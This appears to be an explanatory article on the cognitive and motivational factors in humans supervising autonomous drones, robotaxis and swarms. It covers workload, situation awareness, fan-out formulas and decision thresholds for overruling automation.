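# Human cognitive and motivational factors in supervising highly autonomous unmanned systems

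## What supervising an unmanned system involves

An unmanned (or uncrewed) system is a vehicle or robot that operates in the air, on land or at sea with no operator aboard. A person still decides where it goes, watches what it does and is responsible for the result. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) argued in *Two Chapters of Technical Report* that there are "no truly uninhabited systems", because an operator always takes some part in controlling them. They were writing about military vehicles for a NATO task group, but the point also applies to driverless taxis.

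Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. As autonomy increases, the operator steers less and supervises more. The work then depends less on manual skill and more on whether the operator stays alert, knows when to doubt the system, keeps calm and cares how the mission turns out.

### From steering to supervising

*Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes four modes of operation, following an earlier classification by Huang. In remote control, the operator controls the vehicle continuously without video or any other sensor feed, as a hobbyist flies a model aircraft by watching it. In teleoperation, control is also continuous, but the operator sees through the vehicle's sensors. In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator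 plans the mission and intervenes when necessary. In the fully autonomous mode, the vehicle completes its mission without human intervention.

People often describe the same range by the human's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Wang and Kosowski place the remote controller and the teleoperator in the loop, the supervisor of a semi-autonomous vehicle on the loop, and everyone out of the loop under full autonomy. Writers use these terms loosely, though. Draper and colleagues use "in the loop" for any human involvement, and in debates about weapons the phrase often means that a human must approve each strike.

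"Autonomous" is used even more loosely. The IEEE SMC lecture abstract *Unmanned Systems Research and a Framework of Autonomous and Automated Agents* reserves the word for an agent that is viable in its surroundings, performs its task independently and governs itself in forming goals. By this definition, a drone that finds its own way to a target someone else has chosen is only automated, because it did not form the goal itself. The lecturer adds that a truly autonomous agent should place none of automation's usual demands on people. No system described below comes close to that standard, so each still has a supervisor.

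Supervisory control is control in which a person plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns while a computer does the direct controlling. The five verbs come from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Take a coastguard operator whose drone is searching for a missing boat:

1. **Plan.** She decides which stretch of water to search, and in what pattern.
2. **Instruct.** She enters the area, the altitude limits and the fuel reserve. (Wang and Kosowski's word for this step is "teaching".)
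3. **Monitor.** She watches the drone's progress and its camera picture.
4. **Intervene.** She changes the plan or takes over when something goes wrong.
5. **Learn.** She finds out that the drone mistakes whitecaps for hulls, and allows for it next time.

Distance makes several of these harder. Draper and colleagues point out that delay in the data link can make manual flying impossible, so the operator has to rely on the onboard guidance. A low-bandwidth link or a poorly placed camera gives her a "keyhole" view of the scene, and if the link drops she can neither see nor act. Her flying skill also decays over the years, so an abnormal situation that the automation can't handle can overload her. Draper and colleagues also note an often overlooked advantage of working remotely. A ground station may have more bandwidth and more sources of information than any cockpit, and a remote crew with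 a good display could understand the situation better than a crew on board.

Unmanned systems keep a human supervisor partly because their software is what engineers call brittle. Designers fix a program's responses in advance, and it then meets circumstances they did not foresee. How often this happens depends on the software, and the software of 2006 is a poor guide to today's. Draper and colleagues gave a second reason, which is less dated. They wrote that a machine cannot appreciate the effects of lethal force, and that someone who can should authorize it.

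The US Department of Defense expected one supervisor, helped by automation, to do work that two or three people were then doing, and to do it for several vehicles and missions at once. Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* to find out what such a supervisor would need. They concluded that the displays of the day did not meet operators' needs even for a single vehicle. An earlier attempt to give Predator operators several aircraft had met with limited success. They also cite 2012 accident rates of 9.31 per 100,000 flight hours for the US Air Force's three largest unmanned types and 3.03 for its whole fleet. These rates include engine failures as well as operator errors, so they are weak evidence about supervision. Their better argument is that the supervisor's attention and memory will not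 improve even as vehicles improve a great deal.

### Consent and exception

How much the supervisor has to do depends on what the system does when she doesn't respond. Suppose the coastguard drone detects a squall ahead and computes a route around it. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the supervisor approves, so the drone displays the new route but stays on the old one until she accepts. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the supervisor stops it within a set time, so the drone displays the new route with, say, a thirty-second countdown and turns when it ends.

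Suppose she is busy with a second drone and misses the message. Under consent, her silence counts as a refusal, so the first drone flies on into the squall. Under exception, her silence counts as permission, so the drone turns away, which is fine unless the new route crosses the approach to an airport.

Wang and Kosowski name a typical failure for each. With consent, approvals pile up until they overload the operator. With exception, the operator may fall into automation bias, following a machine's recommendation without adequately checking it against other evidence. These failures can overlap, since an operator with forty approvals waiting may well click through them unread, and consent then works much like exception. A designer can also use different rules for different functions. Draper and colleagues describe an aircraft that must be able to continue its mission through jamming but may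 use force only if the operator has authorized it.

### Three versions of the job

*How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (LB.ua, 2026) describes the work of Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones. The account comes from the unit's deputy commander for unmanned systems development, known as Yuriy-Phoenix. The unit first flew a remotely piloted aircraft in May 2022. Early flights covered 3 to 5 kilometres; special aircraft can now fly 65 kilometres one way. Training takes about a month and covers subjects from aerodynamics and radios to using a generator. The unit's programmers have also written software that helps pilots drop more accurately under certain conditions and takes half an hour to learn.

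Long flights are an inefficient use of pilots. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (August 2026) reports that a target may lie more than 25 minutes from the launch point, and that a mass raid used to need one pilot for every drone. With route-planning software, a single pilot in Lasar's Group can now handle up to five bombers, taking over each one only for the few minutes in which it aims and drops. Within a single raid, the pilot therefore switches between supervising bombers in transit and something close to teleoperating them over the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a similar division across Ukraine's forces, with partial autonomy most advanced in the air and human oversight still critical in decisions to engage.

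Pilots who skip the transit may miss useful information. Phoenix recalls seeing shelling and rocket launches on the way to a target and passing the information on. A pilot who joins for the last few minutes doesn't see what is happening along the route. Neither account compares hit rates or mistakes for pilots with five bombers and pilots with one, so nobody outside the unit can tell how using fewer pilots affects performance. Automation doesn't always save people, either. Yevhen Lesin, of another Ukrainian drone brigade, told reporters that automated launch from ground robots requires more people.

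Waymo's remote assistance agents answer specific requests from a robotaxi's driving software, which may use or reject their advice (*Advice, not control*, Waymo, 2026). They do not watch a car or a group of cars. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any one time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one to 43. Because the agents are not supervising these vehicles, the ratio does not measure fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. By 30 November the fleet had grown to 4,488, the number of vehicles Waymo recalled (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers, 2026).

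Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work in February 2026, and their answers differed. Interiano (2026) replied for the trucking company Aurora, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that its specialists can only advise and that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's assistants suggest driving choices or approve those its vehicles propose outside their pre-approved behavior. This is close to management by consent, except that the software may still decline to act. Tesla's operators can drive the car themselves as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. He added that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the software resolves the vast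 majority of requests before the human agent has answered.

Sheridan's list no longer fits this job very well. The Waymo agent hardly plans, does not monitor, and intervenes only when the software requests help, so the software has to detect when it needs help. The agent doesn't have to watch for hours, but sees each scene without having followed what led up to it and has to understand it in moments.

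An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how that can go wrong. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB, the US transport accident agency, reported that an agent in Michigan replied "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The agent's reply was more than advice. Software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question of fact that it could not settle itself.

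Some of the work comes after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to a second NTSB account. Regulators have begun to treat remote work of this kind as an occupation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The workload remains secret. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their assistants step in.

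In the third version, the supervisor is in a cockpit. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The fighter pilot gives an escort a task, such as searching an area or holding a position, and the escort's software does the flying. General Atomics, one of the manufacturers, reported in November 2025 that the pilot of a single-seat F-22 had directed the company's MQ-20 drone from a tablet in flight. Unlike the pilot in Ukraine or the agent in Michigan, this supervisor must also fly her own aircraft and may be under fire. The demonstration showed that the link and the tablet work, but not what the pilot neglects while looking at the tablet. Wang and Kosowski cite trials in which one operator controlled up to eight ground vehicles, or a boat and three drones, but these took place in simulators.

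### Thinking, feeling, striving and valuing

These jobs demand more than skill. Phoenix would rather train a motivated beginner than an overconfident experienced pilot, and he says that morale among reconnaissance crews improved once people began talking about how important their work was. Such observations fit an old scheme in psychology that divides the mind into cognition (thinking), affect (feeling) and conation (striving, which includes both motivation and intention).

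In *The Trilogy of Mind* (1980), the American psychologist Ernest Hilgard traced the division to eighteenth-century German faculty psychology, which treated the mind as a set of distinct powers. British and American psychologists adopted it in the nineteenth century. It had gone out of style by 1980, but Hilgard thought it could still help psychologists see what they were neglecting while the study of cognition flourished.

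Wang and Kosowski list five human attributes that affect the performance of unmanned systems. Three are cognitive: workload, attention together with situation awareness, and learning. The fourth, trust, is part belief and part feeling. The fifth, "human value-added", is a form of conation, since it describes how motivated the operator is to improve on the machine's plan. In simulator trials, motivated intervention did raise performance, especially where the automation was brittle. The list omits fear and distress, perhaps because the evidence comes from simulators, where no lives are at risk.

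Values are what a person holds to be right or worth protecting, and people use them to rank outcomes and set limits on action. The old scheme divides them between feeling and striving. They need their own category because an operator can understand the situation, feel calm, be eager to finish the mission, and still be about to do something wrong. A limit she accepts would stop her, while more motivation would only make matters worse.

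These categories are useful because they separate causes that need different remedies, although the mind is not actually divided this way. Fear narrows attention, boredom is both a feeling and a loss of motive, and a tired operator thinks, feels and tries less well all at once. Suppose that the coastguard operator lets a bad route stand. If she had too many drones to watch, she needs fewer of them or a better display. If she was still shaken by a body she had seen on the camera an hour before, she needs relief and support, and a new display will not help. If she was bored, her job needs to change, and if she believed that the machine's choices were not her responsibility, she needs clearer authority. The categories help only as far as somebody can tell the causes apart in practice, which is especially hard with trust.

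Human systems integration (HSI) is the systems-engineering discipline that brings staffing, selection, training, interface design, safety and related human concerns into a system's design from the start. Its practitioners try to decide how many drones an operator will supervise and what her display will show while those decisions are still easy to change.

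## Attention, situation awareness and workload

An operator steering one drone mostly looks where it is going, but an operator supervising four must repeatedly choose which one to look at, recall what it was doing and deal with it. Attention is the limited mental capacity that the operator divides among the drones, and research on supervising several vehicles is largely about the limits of this capacity.

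Choosing which vehicle to help takes up some of the operator's attention. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme describe her choices with two quantities. Her selection strategy is how she ranks the vehicles that could use her help, and her switching time is how long she takes to settle on the next one. Switching time includes both orienting herself and watching, because a log of her actions doesn't distinguish them. After the switch, her memory of one task can interfere with the next, according to the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018).

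Tasks also interfere with each other more when they need the same sense. The coastguard operator can listen to the radio while she watches a camera picture, but she can't study two camera pictures at once. A second drone that reports by voice may therefore add less to her workload than one that sends video.

### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. A pilot who flies by hand picks up much of this awareness while flying, but a supervisor has to get it from a display and can fail at any of the three levels.

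The first two failures both occurred in a field exercise in November 2021, part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At an army site built to resemble a town, one person in a virtual-reality headset commanded a swarm, meaning many robots that an operator directs mostly in groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) recorded the commanders' workload in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

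On 17 November, a day of record gusts, the commander launched drones but could not perceive where they were because the display did not receive their positions. Older quadcopters began falling, probably because of the wind, while colleagues urged the commander to recall the drones. The commander could not give orders until the feed returned, and began the recall six minutes after the launch.

The day before, the commander could see the vehicles but had trouble telling what their movements meant. A drone flew home both when it had finished its task and when a mock enemy had disabled it under the rules of the exercise. The highest workload estimate of the exercise came while the commander was working out why some vehicles were returning and what had happened to others stuck over the launch area.

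Projection depends on a mental model, the operator's internal picture of how the system behaves. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) note in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that predicting a system requires a comprehensive model of it, and that the model can diverge from reality when the system changes. Suppose a drone's software chooses between a short route over unmapped ground and a longer one over mapped ground. The supervisor cannot predict when the drone will arrive unless she knows how the software weighs the two routes. A software update may change that weighting without changing how her screen looks.

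These failures need different fixes. A better data link would have helped on 17 November, and a display that distinguished the disabled drones from the finished ones would have helped on 16 November. Neither would help an operator who doesn't know how the route planner works.

### Workload, utilisation and the inverted U

Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited mental resources. Researchers estimate it with questionnaires and body sensors, but the simplest proxy is utilisation, the share of mission time in which the operator is busy. Wang and Kosowski explain that busy time includes making decisions, such as replanning a route or approving an attack, but excludes monitoring. An operator who spends 15 minutes of an hour replanning and the other 45 monitoring has a utilisation of 25%, even if the monitoring was demanding.

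Many researchers expect performance to follow an inverted U as workload rises, peaking somewhere between the extremes. Tasks arrive faster than the operator can handle them when workload is too high, and her attention drifts when it is too low. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) links very low workload to the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a supervisor has lost track of events by the time she has to act.

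There is good reason to doubt that a single curve describes all this. The curve was inspired by the Yerkes-Dodson law, which goes back to a 1908 paper on how the strength of an electric shock affects how quickly mice learn. A shock is very different from a backlog of approvals, so the curve for operators needs its own evidence.

Such evidence is hard to get because the curve fits almost any result. If an operator performs poorly, a researcher can place her on either side of the peak afterwards. The curve predicts performance only if the researcher specifies beforehand where the peak lies.

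Researchers also disagree about which measure of workload belongs on the horizontal axis. Utilisation excludes monitoring, and people's own ratings often differ from what sensors suggest. On the busiest day of the swarm exercise, eight of the commander's thirteen ratings were below the estimate that Adams and colleagues computed for the same minute, and five were above it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, found that people rated the same number of drones as more or less work depending on how many they had watched just before. They also cite an earlier finding that drone controllers did better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant. A curve that assigns one level of performance to each level of workload cannot account for either result.

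The curve is still a reasonable warning against the extremes, but a designer can't use it to work out how many drones to give the coastguard operator, which is what fan-out was meant for.

### Deriving fan-out

According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out in 2003 for robots that are all alike. Fan-out is calculated from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend with it to restore or maintain that performance.

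Suppose a drone can manage alone for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 30. When the operator finishes with the first drone, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can serve 120 ÷ 30 = 4 others. With the first drone included, she can run five:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

Each drone operates alone for 120 seconds and then takes 30 seconds of the operator's time, so its cycle lasts 150 seconds. Five interactions also take 150 seconds, so with five drones her utilisation is 100% and she has no time to look around or think about what comes next. Five is therefore the most she can handle, and a poor target if the inverted U is even roughly right.

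It is also too high, because the operator doesn't turn to each drone at the instant it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, slides for an engineering course, list three sources of delay:

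- **Interaction:** the operator is working out the problem and carrying out a solution.
- **Queue:** she is busy with another vehicle.
- **Situation awareness:** she has not yet responded to the new situation.

In its simplest form, the correction adds waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average, the operator can run only three:

fan-out = 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3

This sum fits some kinds of waiting better than others. If the operator needs 30 seconds to discover which drone is in trouble, each service takes 60 seconds of her time. But when a drone waits in a queue, she spends those 30 seconds serving another drone. The formula already includes that work, so the correction is only a rough penalty for queues.

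Even so, the formula can help designers decide what to improve. Without waiting, either halving the interaction time to 15 seconds or doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds raises the fan-out from five to nine. With 30 seconds of waiting, doubling the neglect time raises the fan-out from three to five, but halving the interaction time raises it only to about 3.7, which is too little to add a drone.

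In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of identical, independent drones, including the time drones spend waiting for the operator lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Management by exception should shorten queues because vehicles carry on without an answer. Yet in a highly automated system of this kind, waits caused by lost situation awareness still cut capacity by 36% on their own. In the example above, a 67% cut would leave fewer than two drones and a 36% cut about three. These percentages come from one simulation, but they suggest that more automation can disappoint because it reduces the number of requests without helping an operator who has missed an important one.

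### From averages to queues

The fan-out formula uses averages, so it doesn't account for real requests coming in bunches. In Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, one pilot may have five bombers on a raid. If the flight out takes 25 minutes and each attack takes five, the formula gives six bombers per pilot. A pilot can handle that many only if the bombers reach their targets one after another. If five arrive together, the fifth waits 20 minutes over enemy territory.

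A discrete event simulation handles bunching by stepping through a mission from one event to the next. Crandall and colleagues built one from recordings of real operators. Each round of it runs as follows:

1. The program draws a switching time from the recorded ones, and all the vehicles carry on by themselves while that time passes.
2. It picks a vehicle for the simulated operator to serve, using the preferences that operators showed in similar situations.
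3. It draws a recorded interaction, which determines how long the service takes and what state the vehicle ends in. The other vehicles go on without attention.
4. It draws a recorded sequence of what such a vehicle does once the operator leaves it, and starts again.

To test the method, the researchers had 64 paid volunteers direct simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. After eight minutes, the simulated building blew up with any robots still inside. Each volunteer worked with two, four, six and eight robots in varied order. To pick up an object, the volunteer had to find an American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image.

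A quarter of the volunteers had no help. A second group had a program that suggested two cities and was right 70 to 75% of the time. A third group had robots that, in some situations, chose their own next destination unless the volunteer overruled them within 15 seconds, a form of management by exception. The last group had both aids.

Larger teams fetched more objects up to six robots, but teams of eight fetched no more than teams of six. Teams of six or eight also lost more robots than teams of four, so the limit would have been lower than six for a mission in which losing a robot was unacceptable. Only the two aids together produced a statistically significant gain in objects fetched over no help.

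Crandall and colleagues then built their model from the unaided group's data alone and used it to predict the other three groups' results. To model the city-suggesting program, they shortened each recorded search by about five seconds. After a correction for the model's known errors, nearly all the predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the volunteers' results. The clearest miss was for pairs of robots that chose their own destinations, where the model predicted fewer losses than the volunteers suffered. The researchers suggest, without evidence, that over-trust might explain this miss, but their model has no term for trust.

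This is a better tool than the formula because a designer can test an aid on paper before building it. But it needs recordings of a similar system. It also assumes that an aid changes only the part of the job it was meant for, that the robots work independently, and that the operator handles them one at a time. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies the approach to mixed fleets, describing a test bed in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

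### One commander and a hundred robots

An operator may be able to supervise many more robots by commanding them in groups than by commanding them one at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. When each robot needs its own orders, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. If one order moves ten robots, a fan-out of five can mean five groups, or fifty robots. Several studies in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* found that workload hardly changed with swarm size under this kind of group control.

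Commanders in the DARPA exercise gave orders called tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software could choose which robots to send. Drones with low batteries arranged their own replacements. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared a tactic to a quarterback's play and said that workload rose while the commander was preparing one and dropped once it was under way. Launching a ready-made mission plan barely changed workload.

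Adams and colleagues collected data from two commanders over twelve shifts. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and an algorithm used these data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, during the network failures of 17 November. No estimate was low enough to count as underload.

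The evidence supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that one person can supervise a hundred robots. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had used it for years, so their performance is weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier or firefighter would do. Safety spotters, battery changers and other staff worked alongside them. Some of the vehicles were simulated, and mock enemies disabled many of the real ones early in a shift. The researchers also didn't test a smaller swarm on the same mission, so the exercise can't show how much more attention the extra robots required.

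The workload figures are also incomplete. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in an average value for visual load from a model of another task. One commander ranked vision as the largest part of the work. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. The true overload rate could plausibly be well above 3.1%.

The variation between shifts is more informative than the overall rate. On 16 November, official visitors watched the first 35 minutes while the team tried to keep as many drones as possible in the air, and 16% of estimates showed overload. After the visitors left, overload fell to 5% because the pace had slackened, even though the team added 30 simulated vehicles to the 91 real ones. Stress probably inflated the earlier figure, because it raises heart rate and breathing.

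One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the automatic assignment of vehicles could not be trusted. The software was mixing real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff. Instead of directing groups, the commander had to make a hundred individual choices. An operator who can manage a swarm when group control works may be able to manage only a handful of vehicles when it fails, and it is likely to fail when things are already going wrong.

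### When the number of drones changes

Robots fail, run out of power or join late, so a supervisor rarely oversees the same number for long. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of such changes with 34 people recruited online, 16 in one study and 18 in another. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. The second used 8 to 24 and changed it by up to 16.

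Small changes had little effect on accuracy but did affect workload ratings. After a small increase, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, an effect the researchers call "workload residue". With jumps of eight or more, the differences in workload ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

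The paper reports no significance tests, so the pattern needs further testing. Alternatively, people may adjust each rating from the one they have just given, which would produce the same "residue" without any lingering effort and would fit with accuracy staying flat. The paper recommends that designers ease operators in with small increases and use large changes to reset them. The advice on small increases is harmless, but a large increase made people less accurate in this experiment, so only a large decrease looks like a safe reset.

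The participants also had nothing to command. According to the study, software can do most monitoring of this kind, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### When the machine decides more

Designers can also keep the number of vehicles the same and automate more of the decision. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 41 people, averaging 24 years old, who each supervised four simulated drones on five-minute searches for soldiers. More than half had never used a drone. In the manual condition, the drones photographed people and the participant classified them as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the advice condition, the drone suggested a classification, and in the consent condition, it filled one in for the participant to confirm. In the veto condition, the drone classified the target immediately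 and the participant could correct it afterwards, which gave the participant less control than management by exception with a countdown.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (questionnaire, 0 to 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose the wrong convoy route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants were more accurate, had a lower workload and reported less stress with consent and veto than with manual and advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly. Advice saved almost no work, probably because participants still had to examine each picture and enter an answer. This suggests that advice frees attention only when it removes a step from the task.

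Veto has a weakness that the averages do not show. The drones missed two of 26 targets in each mission and mislabelled two of the 24 they found, so alone they would have got about 85% right. If the scores count all 26, supervision under veto added roughly one correct target per mission. Participants also left more of the drones' labelling errors uncorrected under veto than under consent. They had lower workload and spare attention under veto, but did not use that attention for checking.

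Rebensky and colleagues interpret the route choices as further support for the middle levels because consent and advice kept people involved. The counts are too small to support that interpretation, since veto and consent differ by only one person. The finding about uncorrected errors deserves more weight because it fits the fan-out simulation's results on awareness under management by exception.

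### Three aircraft, and a cockpit

Civil aviation is starting with far fewer than a hundred aircraft per supervisor. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the aircraft maker Wisk and NASA had completed a simulation in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three autonomous aircraft. The aircraft flew fixed routes in the San Francisco Bay Area among conventional traffic, and the supervisor talked to air traffic controllers during routine flights and emergencies. Researchers measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload. The report gives no results, so for now the exercise shows only what the two organisations consider worth testing.

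A radio call from an air traffic controller takes interaction time whether or not the aircraft needs help, and a supervisor can hold only one conversation at a time. Better onboard autonomy won't shorten the call. Radio calls are one reason why a result from a swarm at a closed army site doesn't carry over to airspace shared with airliners.

A fighter pilot with escort drones can supervise even fewer. If flying her own aircraft uses half her time, an interaction that needs 30 seconds of attention takes 60 seconds, and she can supervise three drones instead of the five in the earlier example. Combat would reduce the number further. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, warned a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators, and that once all the sensors are connected "we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick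 (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, adds that past proposals range from three to eight drones per fighter, and that it is unclear which number the Air Force now expects.

Cropsey gave no measurements, but his judgement carries weight because his office is buying the aircraft and has little to gain by exaggerating the problem. His remedy is an interface that, like a smartphone's, is simple to use despite its internal complexity. Adams makes a similar case with a cash machine, whose users don't need to know how the bank moves the money. Simple displays take less attention, but operators still need details of single vehicles to diagnose a fault, as Hunt and colleagues note. The pilot would need a simple display most of the time and a detailed one when a fault occurs, and switching between them also takes time.

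### Can there be a universal ratio?

The figures in this section range from three aircraft to about a hundred robots per person. Neglect time depends on the vehicle and the weather, interaction time on the interface and the task, and waiting time on how many problems occur at once. Differences in operator skill alone can't explain so wide a range. A number that works for small robots in an empty training town is therefore almost useless to an airline. Hunt and colleagues call a universal swarm size impractical for this reason, and the evidence supports them.

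Even for a single system, engineers alone can't settle how many robots one operator should supervise, because fan-out refers to an "acceptable" level of performance, which someone has to define. In the timed experiment by Crandall and colleagues, operators lost one point for each robot lost and earned one for each object fetched. If losing a robot had cancelled out ten objects, or if the robots had carried passengers, the best team would probably have been smaller, even with the same operators and software.

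Regulators want a fixed ratio of drones to operators because they can enforce it, and employers need one to know how many people to hire. They can set a ratio for a specific vehicle, task and interface, with a stated tolerance for losses, and they should base it on bad days as well as average ones. Most models treat failures as independent, but a gust or a network fault hits every drone at once, as happened on 17 November, and all of them then need the operator in the same minute. An operator who can supervise twenty drones in calm air may therefore need colleagues on call, or drones that can land safely on their own.

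## Judgement: when to overrule the machine

An operator who is watching the right drone and understands what it is doing still has to decide whether to let it continue. This takes judgement, which means weighing incomplete evidence and possible consequences. Situation awareness provides the evidence, but two operators who agree on what is happening can still decide differently because one has more to lose from a mistake.

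Judgement also differs from following a rule. A rule such as "return at 20% battery" settles in advance when to return, so the operator only has to read the gauge. She needs judgement when the battery reaches 20% just as the camera shows someone waving.

Suppose a coastguard drone reports an area clear and sets off for the next one, but the operator thinks she saw something orange in the water on the last pass. Sending the drone back for nothing would lose ten minutes of searching elsewhere, but somebody may drown if she lets it go on and the orange thing was a life jacket.

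### A threshold for intervening

A supervisor can err by overruling the machine when it is right (a needless intervention) or by letting its wrong decision stand (a missed error). Let C(needless intervention) and C(missed error) be the extra harm each mistake causes compared with the right choice, and let p be the probability that the machine is wrong.

If she overrules the machine, she pays only when it was right, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(needless intervention). If she lets the decision stand, she pays only when it was wrong, so her expected cost is p × C(missed error). Overruling is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

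overrule when p > C(needless intervention) ÷ [C(needless intervention) + C(missed error)]

If missing a machine error and overruling a correct decision are equally harmful, a supervisor should overrule only when the machine is more likely wrong than right. If missing an error is 19 times as harmful, she should overrule when the probability of error exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, so she can be right to overrule a machine she believes is probably correct.

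Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, start from a medical version of this threshold that was then almost fifty years old. They think few doctors use it because it requires a number for every consequence. They instead start with p and ask how many times worse failing to treat an ill patient would have to be than treating a healthy one to justify treatment, which is (1 − p) ÷ p. In one of their cases, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Failing to treat her would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and they judge that it isn't. The coastguard operator can't measure a drowning in minutes of flight time, but she can easily say whether it is 16 times as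 bad as a ten-minute detour.

An operator may also overrule a machine that has made no mistake about the facts. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) allows the human and the machine to assign different values to the same outcomes. The human might, for instance, treat mistaking a civilian for a target as a very serious error. Both could then estimate a 90% chance that a vehicle is hostile but reach different decisions about whether that is enough to fire.

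### One error in a hundred

The harder part is estimating p. Suppose the machine errs once in 100 decisions. The operator's check catches 80% of its errors but also wrongly flags 10% of its correct decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Machine right | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

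Only 8 of the 107 flagged decisions are wrong, so a flagged decision has about a 7.5% chance of being an error. Overruling the machine is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 99 ÷ 8, or about 12, times as much harm as a needless intervention. It easily does when there may be a swimmer in the water. If a delivery drone has picked a slightly odd route, the harm is probably too small, and its operator should let the route stand despite her doubt.

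Many people would guess a much higher figure than 7.5% because the check catches most errors, but they forget how many correct decisions there are for it to flag by accident. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated probabilities of this kind.

A designer therefore gains more by reducing false flags than by catching more errors. If the check caught every error, a flagged decision would still have only a 9% chance of being wrong. If the check instead wrongly flagged 1% of correct decisions rather than 10%, that chance would be about 45%.

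A second check can help almost as much. If the operator rechecks the flagged decisions with an independent test of the same quality, a second flag means about a 39% chance of error. Looking again at the same blurred picture is not an independent test, so a second camera angle or a radio call to a nearby ship would help more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating information a person shares with the machine as separate evidence.

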